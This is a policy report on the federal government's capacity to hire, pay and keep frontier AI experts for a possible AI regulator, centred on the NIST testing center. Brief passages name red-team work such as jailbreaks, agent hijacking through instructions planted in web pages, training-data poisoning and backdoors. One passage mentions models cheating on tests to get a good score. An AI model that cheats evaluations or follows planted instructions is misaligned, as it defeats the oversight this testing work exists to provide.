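# Federal government capacity to hire and retain frontier AI technical talent

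## How the federal government hires and pays technical experts

A common objection to any US regulator for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is that the federal government cannot hire or keep the people the regulator would need, who understand frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). On this view, the companies that train these models pay far more and hire far faster.

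People who want more AI expertise in government make similar complaints about how it hires and pays people. Mahmood (2026) wrote that "pay caps, slow hiring, and divestment rules make government uncompetitive with industry" in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Divestment rules require officials to sell shares that conflict with their duties, which can be a large sacrifice for someone who holds stock in an AI company.

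A frontier AI expert is someone able to build, test or secure frontier models. An evaluation engineer writes and runs tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in real software, and has to notice when a model has cheated to get a good score. A red-team researcher attacks the model, for example by looking for jailbreaks (prompts that get past its safeguards) or by hijacking an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) with instructions planted in a web page it will read. A model security specialist defends the system against threats such as poisoned training data or a hidden backdoor. All of this work appears in *Careers at CAISSI*, the recruitment page for the AI testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

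Most of the people agencies count as "AI hires" do not work on frontier models. A data scientist at a benefits agency may build a statistical model that flags suspicious claims, and an IT specialist may install and maintain AI tools the agency has bought. Neither of these skilled jobs requires knowing how a frontier model is trained or how it fails under attack. Federal job categories blur the difference. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets hiring and pay rules for most of the government. Its special hiring authority for AI jobs covers IT specialists as well as computer scientists and computer engineers, from fairly junior grades upward. A count of federal AI hires is therefore a poor guide to how many people in government could test a frontier model.

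### An ordinary hire, step by step

Most federal civilian jobs belong to the competitive service, which agencies must fill by open competition on merit. The principle dates to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which Congress passed to replace political patronage. About 1.2 million people held competitive service jobs in September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). The remaining jobs are in the excepted service, which has looser hiring rules, or the Senior Executive Service, which consists of top managers.

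Before an agency can post a competitive-service job for an engineer to test frontier models, its strategic hiring committee must approve the vacancy. President Trump ordered agencies to set up these committees in October 2025. Personnel staff then do a job analysis, which lists the job's tasks and the knowledge and skills they require. An agency can reuse an old analysis for a familiar job but should write a new one when the position is unlike any other it has, as a frontier model evaluator would be at most agencies. The staff also use OPM's standards to assign the job an occupational category and a grade, and the grade largely determines the pay.

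The agency then advertises the job on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, because federal law requires public notice. The engineer sees the duties, starting pay, qualifications and deadline. All but the most junior jobs also have four essay questions, which OPM and the White House introduced in May 2025 as part of the Merit Hiring Plan. One is how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities.

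When the posting closes, personnel staff check whether applicants are eligible, which in most cases means being a US citizen and at least 18, and then whether they meet the minimum qualifications. Next they rank those who remain. For years many personnel offices did this mainly with questionnaires that had applicants rate their own skills, often from one to five, so a strong engineer who claimed a three could rank below a weaker one who claimed a five. In the Chance to Compete Act of 2024, Congress told OPM to move away from self-rating, and since May 2025 agencies have had to use at least one technical or alternative assessment in every competitive hire. They may buy the assessment from outside experts, which is probably essential for an agency with nobody on staff who could write a test for a frontier AI job.

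Under the current ranking method, the "rule of many," the agency sets a passing score and sends the hiring manager enough names to choose from among the applicants who reached it. Eligible veterans get preference. The manager then interviews candidates and makes an offer. Federal law gives agencies wide discretion at this stage, including over how many candidates to interview.

After making an offer, the agency still has to complete a background investigation and find the engineer suitable for federal employment before they can start work. A job that involves classified information also requires a security clearance, which can take much longer.

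The engineer then starts work as a probationary employee. During probation, the agency can dismiss the employee with little notice and few rights of appeal. Afterwards, it has to justify a dismissal and may have to defend it before an outside board. OPM's *Direct Hire Authority* gives the probationary period for ordinary competitive appointments as one year, and earlier federal service can count toward it. New staff in the excepted service often wait two years for full appeal rights, and NIST's personnel rules have provided for a probation of one to three years. An agency that recruits a whole team of experts at once therefore has a team with very little job protection for a year or more.

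### What direct hire and the excepted service remove

Direct-hire authority lets agencies skip the middle steps of the standard federal hiring process. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can grant it when an agency faces a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. An agency can request the authority for particular jobs, but it must document the need for each occupation, grade and location. OPM can also grant the authority government-wide on its own initiative.

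In December 2023, OPM authorized direct hiring for AI jobs across the government to support President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump has since revoked the order, but OPM still lists the hiring authority, with an end date of December 31, 2028. It covers grades 9 to 15, the upper part of the main federal pay scale. NIST also has its own direct-hire authority, which *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2019) extended to general engineers, physical scientists and IT managers.

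An agency using direct hire does not have to rate and rank applicants or apply veterans' preference. Once it has given public notice, it can offer the job to any qualified applicant. The agency must still post the vacancy on USAJOBS, give displaced federal workers any priority the rules grant them, check qualifications and citizenship, and complete the background investigation. The new employee still serves a year of probation.

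Mahmood found from public job listings that agencies often use direct hire for technical AI jobs, so the ranking rules already don't apply to many of these jobs. Mahmood concluded that direct hire makes it easier to choose among candidates, but that attracting suitable ones is the greater challenge. That seems right, because faster selection helps little if only weak candidates apply, and direct hire does not change pay.

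Congress, the president or OPM can exempt a position from competitive hiring altogether by placing it in the excepted service. An agency can then recruit a particular person, such as a researcher whose published work it knows, without holding a competition. Veterans' preference still applies to many of these appointments. OPM groups some excepted jobs into categories such as Schedule A and Schedule B, and one Schedule A provision lets an agency with an emergency hire, for up to 60 days, anyone able to do the work. OPM cannot grant direct-hire authority for excepted jobs, because that authority is part of the law on competitive hiring, but an agency that can already recruit the person it wants has little need for it.

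### The General Schedule and the Executive Schedule

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades. Each grade has ten steps, which employees climb mainly through length of service. The government adds a supplement in places where wages are high. A new graduate might start at grade 5 or 7, and senior technical specialists are usually at grade 14 or 15.

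The Executive Schedule is a separate pay scale of five levels for cabinet secretaries, agency heads and other senior appointees. Hardly any engineers will ever be on it, but it limits their pay because Congress uses its levels as ceilings for other employees. A General Schedule salary, including the local supplement, may not exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, which is $197,200 in 2026. In an expensive city such as San Francisco, several steps of grade 15 are capped at that amount, so an employee can move up a step without getting a raise.

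Agencies can place a small number of specialists outside the General Schedule, in "senior-level" or "scientific and professional" posts. Pay for these posts is capped at level III of the Executive Schedule, or at level II if the agency has a certified system for judging performance. The level II cap is $228,000, according to the Federal Register (2026). Bonuses do little to get around these limits because a separate cap applies to an employee's combined salary and awards for the year. For people on the General Schedule, that cap is level I of the Executive Schedule, which Mahmood put at $250,600 for 2025. Congress and OPM have made exceptions for some jobs, but without one, a manager cannot exceed the limits to hire a candidate.

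NIST groups its staff into career paths, including one for scientists and engineers, and each path has five broad pay bands instead of the General Schedule's 15 grades. A band covers a wider range of salaries than a grade, so managers have more room in setting a starting salary. However, NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026), a pay chart for the Washington area, matches the bands to General Schedule grades and has the same $197,200 limit.

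### The federal testing center

The closest thing the federal government has to a regulator of frontier AI is the unit at NIST that tests frontier models. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute to lead federal work on AI safety, including the evaluation of advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, but he left the center inside NIST and gave it a long list of testing duties. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "Super Intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term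 for AI.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official tasks are to evaluate American and foreign models, look for security weaknesses and hidden backdoors in foreign systems, help industry develop voluntary standards, and serve as companies' main contact in government. Its evaluations focus on risks that testers can demonstrate, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

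Six teams do the work. Frontier Assessment measures the general abilities of American and foreign models, often before release, and builds software for running tests quickly and at scale. The Cyber team tests how well models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and the Chem/Bio team runs similar tests in biological design and chemistry. Agent Security tries to hijack AI agents and break their safeguards, then uses the results to write guidelines. Applied Systems studies how models perform in real use and whether the tests measure what they should. Partnerships manages agreements with companies and universities and works on guidelines and voluntary standards.

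The jobs at NIST's CAISI are frontier jobs in the strict sense. In the winter of 2025–26, the center sought AI research engineers and scientists, cyber and biosecurity experts, structural biologists and measurement specialists as staff and collaborators (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*). By September 30, 2026, its careers page listed all six teams as not hiring. That alone doesn't show that recruitment had failed, because a center with a budget of about $10 million a year can run out of money for salaries while it still has applicants.

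The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, and the center later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI joined in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can assess the models' underlying capabilities.

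The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no power to act on its findings. No statute defines its role, and nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to its staff, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026 by Transformer, which covers AI policy. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration imposed export controls on them that year, and its results seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer nonetheless reported that CAISI is widely believed to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

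Other federal efforts are no closer to regulation. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group led by four senior officials, has no statutory authority either, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the testing center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November, the center had no permanent director and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials said in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*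 (2026).

The testing center is therefore the closest test of whether the government could staff a regulator. Its engineers already do much of the technical work that a regulator would need, within the ordinary civil service and its pay ceilings. The comparison is imperfect, and it is hard to know whether a regulator would find hiring easier or harder. A regulator could compel companies to cooperate, which might attract people who want their findings to have consequences. But it would also need far more staff than a small research unit, and some experts who are happy to test models alongside the companies may not want to police firms they hope to work for later.

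## Four views on whether a federal AI regulator could be staffed

Most writers on AI expertise in government agree that frontier AI experts are scarce there, but they disagree about the cause and the remedy. Some conclude that private bodies should oversee the AI companies. Others blame federal pay and hiring rules, which Congress can change. A third view is that experts would serve for less money, but political turmoil in Washington drives them away. A fourth is that the government should borrow experts for short periods instead of employing them. These positions overlap a good deal. Much of this writing is about testing models, buying AI or handling a crisis, so applying it to a regulator takes some extrapolation.

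### The case for leaving oversight to private bodies

The objection to a government regulator has three premises. Overseeing frontier AI takes people who understand how the models work and how they fail. Few people have that understanding, and most of them work for AI companies. These companies can outbid the government for almost anyone they want. If all three premises are true, a regulator will not have enough experts.

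Officials who don't understand AI models may write rules that miss the real dangers or forbid harmless things. An agency that takes a year to fill a post may still be learning to test one model when the developer releases the next. A regulator that can't check what companies tell it has to take their word, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how this leads to regulatory capture, in which the rules come to reflect the interests of the regulated firms. This can happen without corruption, because officials find it hard not to defer to firms that know far more than they do.

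The premise that expertise sits mostly inside the companies has good support. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, described technical expertise in advanced AI as "concentrated in a handful of companies," with the government trying to catch up. Competing companies also keep much of what they learn secret, which widens the gap. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the government to build more of this expertise, wrote that policymakers get few briefings on frontier AI and that these tend to be "high-level and sanitized."

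Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023 that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible" and that no one in government could get regulation right, according to Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?*. He wanted the companies to set reasonable boundaries themselves. Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023) reported that he was particularly worried about premature government rules.

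Schmidt was speaking months before the US and British governments set up their testing bodies, so he had little government work on frontier models to judge by, though he did know something about government software teams. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that he had asked a senior military leader why someone so powerful couldn't get 50 people to work on known software problems. The leader replied that he had tried, but "they were appropriated away from me." His answer concerns budgets at least as much as a shortage of engineers.

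The three premises don't by themselves show that anyone else should lead. Private bodies would also have to be able to recruit the experts that the government can't, and stay independent enough of the AI companies to use those experts well. Schmidt later moved away from leaving matters to the companies, arguing in a January 2024 *Wall Street Journal* essay for a market in AI testing companies.

### Regulatory markets

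Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic had proposed a broader market of this kind in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which a law journal published in an updated version in 2026, develops the argument, starting from what Hadfield and Clark call a technical deficit. Governments can write precise safety rules for familiar products. In Canada, for example, a soft toy fails if its fabric, held at a 45-degree angle, catches fire within a second and the flame then travels five inches in seven seconds or less. Nobody has an equally precise test for whether an AI system is fair, robust or explainable. Inventing such tests will take a lot of research, which Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to do.

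Hadfield and Clark are just as unhappy about leaving AI regulation to industry. Engineers from the companies that will use a technical standard usually make up most of the committee that writes it. Yet many of the committee's choices are political, such as what counts as unfair discrimination when an AI system screens job applicants. Hadfield and Clark call this a democratic deficit, because voters have no control over the people making these choices.

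Under their proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve this outcome, and requires companies to buy the services of one of them. The private regulators compete for customers, but they all have to meet the government's goal. A private regulator of banks, for instance, might build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI systems perform.

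Regulatory markets would make staffing easier because most of the engineers would work for private regulators, which don't have to follow federal pay scales. But the government would have to license those regulators and audit their results. Officials who can't judge a test of a frontier model will also struggle to judge a firm that sells such tests. The government would therefore need fewer experts, perhaps far fewer, but it would still need some.

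Ball proposed a voluntary version for frontier AI. Developers could opt in to oversight by a government-authorized private body. In return, they would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. Several private bodies could compete, each with its own approach.

The staffing objection played a small part in Ball's argument. He accepted that fixed pay scales and slow hiring can keep experts out of government, but observed that the American and British testing bodies had by most accounts "staffed themselves ably" with people willing to put up with these obstacles, so he did not count recruitment among the problems peculiar to government. He worried more that agencies adopt new technology slowly, that companies would not trust a regulator with commercial secrets, and that Congress would underfund it. His example was the Commerce Department bureau that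 enforces export controls on AI chips, which is short of money and relies on outdated computer systems even though the controls often have support from both parties.

### A self-regulator modeled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more centralized plan in July 2026. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees it.

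In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that the new body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, "in order to attract world-class technical talent" and to buy the computing power for large-scale tests. Such a body could presumably pay well above federal salary ceilings, and it wouldn't have to ask Congress for its budget each year.

Hassabis's standards body would answer to the federal government and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests related to national security. He did not argue that the government is incapable of regulating AI. At first, companies would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis expected the body to depend on the companies early on. It would consult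 them while developing its first tests and later build the technical capacity to write its own, which the companies would not see in advance.

In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. He hoped to have the watchdog running by the end of the year.

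The idea quickly attracted powerful supporters, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to Kahn (2026) in *A FINRA for AI?*. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and generally an opponent of technology regulation, said it would be better than having the government try to regulate frontier AI directly. Kahn also cited a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under which the SEC would oversee the new body, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan.

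Other company leaders wanted a stronger role for the state. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favored an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. In June 2026, he called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party," according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. By then, none of the best-known company leaders was defending Schmidt's 2023 position. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before release.

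The main worry about an industry-funded body is that it will go easy on the companies that pay for it. FINRA's record gives some grounds for this. Kahn noted that FINRA labeled no high-risk brokerages as "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to do so. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises firms in securities litigation, found at least 13 that it thought should have received the label.

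Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compared the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen was formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. The three thought a body of this type could work if its designers kept the funding for writing safety standards separate from the industry. They also expected talent to be its scarcest resource, because few people inside or outside government can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way. Moving a regulator off the federal payroll may solve the pay problem, but it doesn't increase the number of people qualified to do this testing.

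### Changing the rules on pay and hiring

People who blame federal rules agree that AI companies outbid the government, but they point out that Congress wrote many of the rules that hold down pay and slow hiring, and that it has made exceptions before. As early as 2016, Brundage and Bryson complained in *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* of "byzantine hiring policies" that put people off government when better-paid jobs were easier to get elsewhere. As a precedent for fixing this, they cited ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for advanced energy research, which the law allows to hire top people quickly and at competitive salaries.

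The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) traced the problem to a pay and job classification system designed in the 1940s for clerical work. The Partnership, a nonprofit that works to improve the civil service, wants pay to reflect the market rate for each occupation. It also found that many personnel offices have little capacity to recruit technical staff and no money for the technical assessments that competitive hiring now requires. The paper covered how agencies use AI, not how they might test frontier models.

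Mahmood wants Congress to let each agency hire up to 20 "Highly Qualified AI Experts" outside the normal hiring rules and pay ranges. They would help agencies buy AI systems, assess foreign models and find regulations to remove, rather than staff a regulator. Some people who are wary of regulation therefore share the diagnosis, which might make it easier for Congress to act on. *A Playbook for AI Policy*, from the Manhattan Institute, another conservative think tank, also recommends recruiting top AI talent into government.

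The Institute for Progress thinks existing law already allows much of what is needed. The testing center could use NIST's current powers to pay senior researchers above the usual ceiling, but it lacks the money. The institute put the center's budget at about $15 million and the cost of all its assigned work at $84 million or more a year. If that is right, Congress could make a large difference through the ordinary budget, without rewriting civil service law.

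This group thinks better pay and faster offers would bring in enough good people, including some who now rule out federal work because the sacrifice is too great. Nobody in the group expects the government to match the largest offers from AI companies, and their case doesn't require it.

### Mission and political stability

Others think the companies' higher pay matters less than it seems. Many researchers care about what their work is for, and a government post can give them things a company can't, such as access to several competitors' unreleased models and a duty to the public rather than to shareholders. On this view, some excellent people will take a large pay cut if the work is serious and they expect to be able to finish it.

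Ball credited the early success of the American and British testing bodies to experts who joined "in the interest of public service." His account is somewhat more credible because he advocates private oversight and had reason to stress the government's failures. Mahmood also wrote that many top AI researchers choose an employer for its mission, its ideology and the feel of a startup. He was less optimistic, though, because he thinks most people see federal work as slow, frustrating and low in prestige. These accounts suggest that mission attracts talent to a small, respected team much more than to an ordinary federal office.

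This view also holds that politics can quickly destroy such a team. In early 2025, an OPM memo about probationary employees alarmed many agencies, and the administration later added a paragraph saying it was not directing them to fire anyone. Ball wrote in his newsletter essay *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the memo could have been an existential threat to the testing center, because virtually everyone there was on probation. The threat passed, but a researcher choosing between a federal job and a company offer could reasonably have counted it as a risk.

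The center's leadership has also been unstable. According to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice of director, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Fall gave no public reason, so his departure alone is weak evidence about why experts leave. Burns's case is more troubling for recruitment because most frontier AI experts have worked for an AI company, and if that background can disqualify someone, the pool of candidates becomes much smaller.

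The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (October 2026) made the political argument, calling for any collective action on AI to include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting immediately. People who hold this view think a higher salary is of limited use if the new employee may lose the job at the next change in policy. They would start by giving the institution a secure place in law and protecting its staff from sudden dismissal.

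### Borrowing experts

Another response is for agencies to borrow experts instead of employing so many permanently, so that they pay for expertise only while they need it. Mahmood put the median pay of software engineers at AI companies above $500,000 a year. At $500,000 each, 200 engineers would cost $100 million a year in pay alone, ten times what Congress appropriated for the testing center in fiscal year 2026. The federal government could afford that, but Congress has not been willing to spend that much.

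The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) applied the idea to national security crises, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack on critical infrastructure or the use of a model to design a biological agent. It found some capable teams in government, but they were often small and overextended. Most relevant experts worked independently or in companies, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers. Agencies could bring some of them in under existing law, but hiring usually takes months, which is too slow for a crisis in which days matter. Security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules add to the delay.

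Its main proposal was a National AI Reserve Corps of outside experts who would get their clearances in advance and join the government when a crisis came. It also recommended contracts that agencies could activate immediately and a new or reformed authority for bringing in people from companies. Mahmood proposed a similar "Tech Force Reserve" for more routine work. It would let technologists serve for up to 130 days a year without giving up their private careers.

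A regulator's needs differ partly from those of a crisis team. It might borrow specialists to investigate an accident, or when a developer releases a model with an unfamiliar ability. But it would also have to follow each company for years, keep track of the company's promises and enforce its own decisions consistently. A rotating group of outsiders is less suited to that, so borrowing probably works best alongside a permanent staff.

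Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining temporary industry staff with career evaluators. They would let AI companies lend technical staff to build shared testing tools while the new body got started. They also want stable careers for evaluators, scholarships that require recipients to serve afterward, and conflict-of-interest rules that keep people from taking evaluation jobs briefly before moving to an AI company.

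Most proposals for strengthening government mix these remedies. Brundage and Bryson wanted the government to both hire experts directly and draw on those in industry and universities. The Partnership for Public Service wants both market-sensitive pay and easier movement in and out of government. Better pay could support a permanent core of experts, a clear mission could help recruit them, and temporary staff could fill the gaps. These proposals all conflict with the view that no such combination would give a regulator enough competent people.

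### Accepting the shortage without rejecting regulation

Some academic work accepts much of the staffing objection but still considers regulation worth pursuing. Charlotte Stix's *Foundations for the Future* (2021) warns that an institution with no technical means of checking claims may cede much of its decision-making power to others. This is close to the argument that a regulator would depend on the companies. Stix concluded that governance institutions should have some technical infrastructure and expertise of their own so that they can check what is possible, though they would not have to match the companies in everything.

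Reuel and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), found that policymakers often lack the information to tell where to intervene and which policies would work. The technical tools for carrying out a policy are often missing as well. They proposed a research program to supply both, including ways to assess risks and enforce rules.

Their work also points to a weakness in the staffing objection, because some of the knowledge the government seems to lack is knowledge no one has yet. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that there is no settled science of frontier assessment and that no institution, public or private, has done it at scale. Ball warned that regulating frontier AI, whether publicly or privately, means answering questions that have no good answers yet. Hiring better people would help develop the missing methods, but moving oversight to a private body would not supply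 them.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

A regulator that must design its own tests and attack the models itself needs a substantial team of frontier AI experts, which makes the shortage a serious problem. A much smaller team may be enough if the regulator mostly checks tests that others have run. Regulatory markets depend on that smaller team being enough. Hassabis's plan depends on it only at first, because he wants the standards body to write its own tests eventually.

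Pay is harder to settle by argument because nearly everyone agrees that it matters to some extent. A regulator needs only enough good frontier AI experts to accept a federal salary, even if the typical expert would not. If 50 suitable people would take the job at the current pay ceiling, the average salary at OpenAI hardly matters, but if only five would, the appeal of the mission won't fill the remaining posts.

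Even candidates who want a federal job may accept another offer if hiring takes too long. Direct-hire authority already removes some steps, so the size of the problem depends on how long the remaining steps take, especially security clearances, and how many candidates take other jobs in the meantime. Congress has to act if the law causes most of the delay, but if the cause is overworked personnel offices, more recruiters and better management might help nearly as much as new legislation.

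A regulator would also have to keep the people it hires. Some turnover is tolerable and may even be useful in a field that changes this fast, because newcomers bring recent knowledge from the companies. Losing most of a team at once is much worse, since it also removes the people who could have trained their replacements. Higher pay would do little to keep people who are leaving for other reasons, such as an administration that has stopped listening to the testing center.

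Experts on loan from AI companies may not be independent. An engineer from OpenAI might know where to look for flaws in an Anthropic model, but would also have a motive to find them. Strict rules on shareholdings and future jobs could reduce the conflict, but they would also deter some of the people the government most wants to recruit. Any private body that recruits from the AI companies and depends on their funding faces the same difficulty.

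## How much expertise a regulator needs on its own staff

The number of frontier AI experts a regulator needs on staff depends on what it takes on. Much of its work is ordinary legal and inspection work, and some technical jobs need only a few people, so overseeing AI companies doesn't necessarily require the large expert staff that the staffing objection assumes. Mahmood thinks a small team of well-informed analysts could have predicted important AI trends, such as the rising demand for electricity, years in advance. Finding a hidden backdoor in a model is much harder than forecasting electricity demand and may need more experts.

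### Which tasks need frontier AI experts

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, an Institute for Law & AI paper on crisis staffing, sorts AI security experts into nine categories. Some do basic research on how to understand and control AI systems. Others evaluate and red-team models, study how several AI agents behave together, monitor running models and their hardware, or remove backdoors and poisoned data. The rest secure a model's code and weights (the numbers it learns in training, which a thief could use to run it), protect the applications that use it, trace contaminated training data, or check safety controls against standards. Few of these experts would need to be able to train a frontier model.

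Lawyers and policy staff would do most of the rule writing, but they would need a frontier AI expert to tell them whether companies could comply and whether anyone could verify compliance. For instance, a rule against releasing models with dangerous hacking abilities is of little use without a test for those abilities and a score above which a model counts as dangerous. A handful of experts could advise on many rules, because agencies usually spend months or years on each one.

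A generalist can check that a company's safety report covers every required topic, but interpreting the test results takes more expertise. Suppose a company reports that its model did badly on a test of whether it could help someone make biological weapons. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it a poor scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and retry a task. The Institute for Progress points out that performance increasingly depends on the scaffold, so testers must experiment to learn what a model can do. Someone who has run such tests would know what to ask the company. The regulator would also want a biologist to judge whether the test resembles the actual work of making a pathogen.

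Designing tests is the task that most needs frontier AI experts. Testing for backdoors or for resistance to attack is still an open research problem, and the Institute for Progress thinks far more people could usefully work on it than its own estimate allows for. It also expects many finished tests to run for years without a major update, which would free engineers for other work. That seems optimistic for tests of ability, which stop being informative once every new model passes them.

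Running tests depends more on good engineers than on researchers. The engineers have to try different scaffolds and examine the results closely, which can mean reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning. They need to do this because it is not obvious from the score whether a model solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

Most security inspection is conventional cybersecurity. An inspector would check who can open the files that contain a model's weights, how the company guards its data centers, and whether it would notice an intruder. A security engineer from a bank or a cloud company could do this without having worked on a frontier model. The Institute for Law & AI found that large technology companies employ many people with relevant security skills, and that these people are more likely to be US citizens than those at frontier AI companies,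 which makes them easier for the government to hire. Checking whether someone has planted a backdoor in the model itself, however, requires a frontier AI expert.

Responding to incidents takes the widest mix of people. *Building AI Surge Capacity* describes seven hypothetical crises and lists the experts that each would require. The theft of a model with strong biological design abilities would require two of the paper's nine categories of expert, while a hidden backdoor in an AI system that defends the power grid would require six. Model evaluation and red-teaming is the only category on all seven lists. If a regulator could keep only one kind of AI expert on its permanent staff, it should probably choose evaluators and borrow the others when it needs them.

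Enforcement depends mainly on investigators and lawyers, who gather evidence, impose penalties and defend them in court. But a company that contests a penalty would bring its own experts to dispute the regulator's tests, so the regulator would need at least one person who could defend those tests under cross-examination, ideally someone who helped design them.

People who know both AI and another field may be the hardest to find. Practitioners told the Institute for Law & AI that experts with world-class knowledge of both AI and a field such as biology are exceedingly rare but often essential. Without them, biologists and AI engineers can take a long time to develop a shared technical language. One interviewee said the government's cyber agencies have many good cybersecurity specialists but an acute shortage of people who can manage projects that combine AI and cybersecurity.

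A regulator therefore needs frontier AI experts mostly to design tests, and to a lesser extent to run them and respond to incidents. It would need fewer if it hired outside auditors to do the testing, but as with regulatory markets, it would still need some.

### How many people a well-funded testing center would employ

The Institute for Progress estimated the cost of everything the Trump administration has asked the federal testing center to do. It took the tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and Commerce Secretary Lutnick's announcement, grouped them into four lines of work, and estimated the staff, computing and other costs of each. To choose staffing levels, it spoke to members of leading AI evaluation organizations and looked at similar bodies, including the British institute.

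The estimate has two versions. A "limited" center would cost $26 million a year. It would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, write basic standards, and meet with outside groups twice a year, but it would have little capacity to work with the intelligence agencies. An "equipped" center would cost $84 million a year and carry out all its assigned tasks. It would run more tests more often, help set international standards, and analyze reports of AI-enabled attacks on banks, utilities and other infrastructure.

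Both versions assume a salary of $195,200, which was the top step of grade 15 in Washington in 2025. The institute multiplies this by 1.8, a ratio based on NIST's budget, to cover the other costs of employing someone, and arrives at about $350,000 per person. It uses the same salary for everyone, which is too high for administrative staff and too low for senior researchers. It then allows for one support employee for every six to ten technical staff and adds 10% for other overhead. Finally, it adds 10% of that total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing.

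At $351,360 per person ($195,200 × 1.8), the equipped center could employ roughly 148 people: 70 to develop tests and standards ($24.6 million), 39 to monitor AI and run tests ($13.7 million), 29 to share findings and work with industry and international standards bodies ($10.2 million), and 10 to bring frontier expertise into government ($3.5 million). Adding 15 to 25 support staff brings the total to 163 to 173.

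Working backward from the full $84 million gives a slightly higher estimate of 184 people. Removing the 18% for contracts and computing and the 10% for overhead (84 ÷ 1.18 ÷ 1.10) leaves about $64.7 million to pay them. The stated ratios don't quite account for the whole budget, so a fair range is 165 to 185 people. The same calculation for the limited center gives 57 people.

Far fewer of these people would be frontier AI experts. The 29 who share findings and work on standards would mostly have other skills, and the remaining 119 would include biologists, cybersecurity specialists and analysts of foreign AI. If half of the 119 were frontier AI experts, which is only a guess, the equipped center would need about 60, a lot to recruit from a small field. The Institute for Law & AI reported that the frontier AI companies employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, many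 of them foreign nationals. It also reported that the testing center had slightly more than 20 staff of all kinds in 2025.

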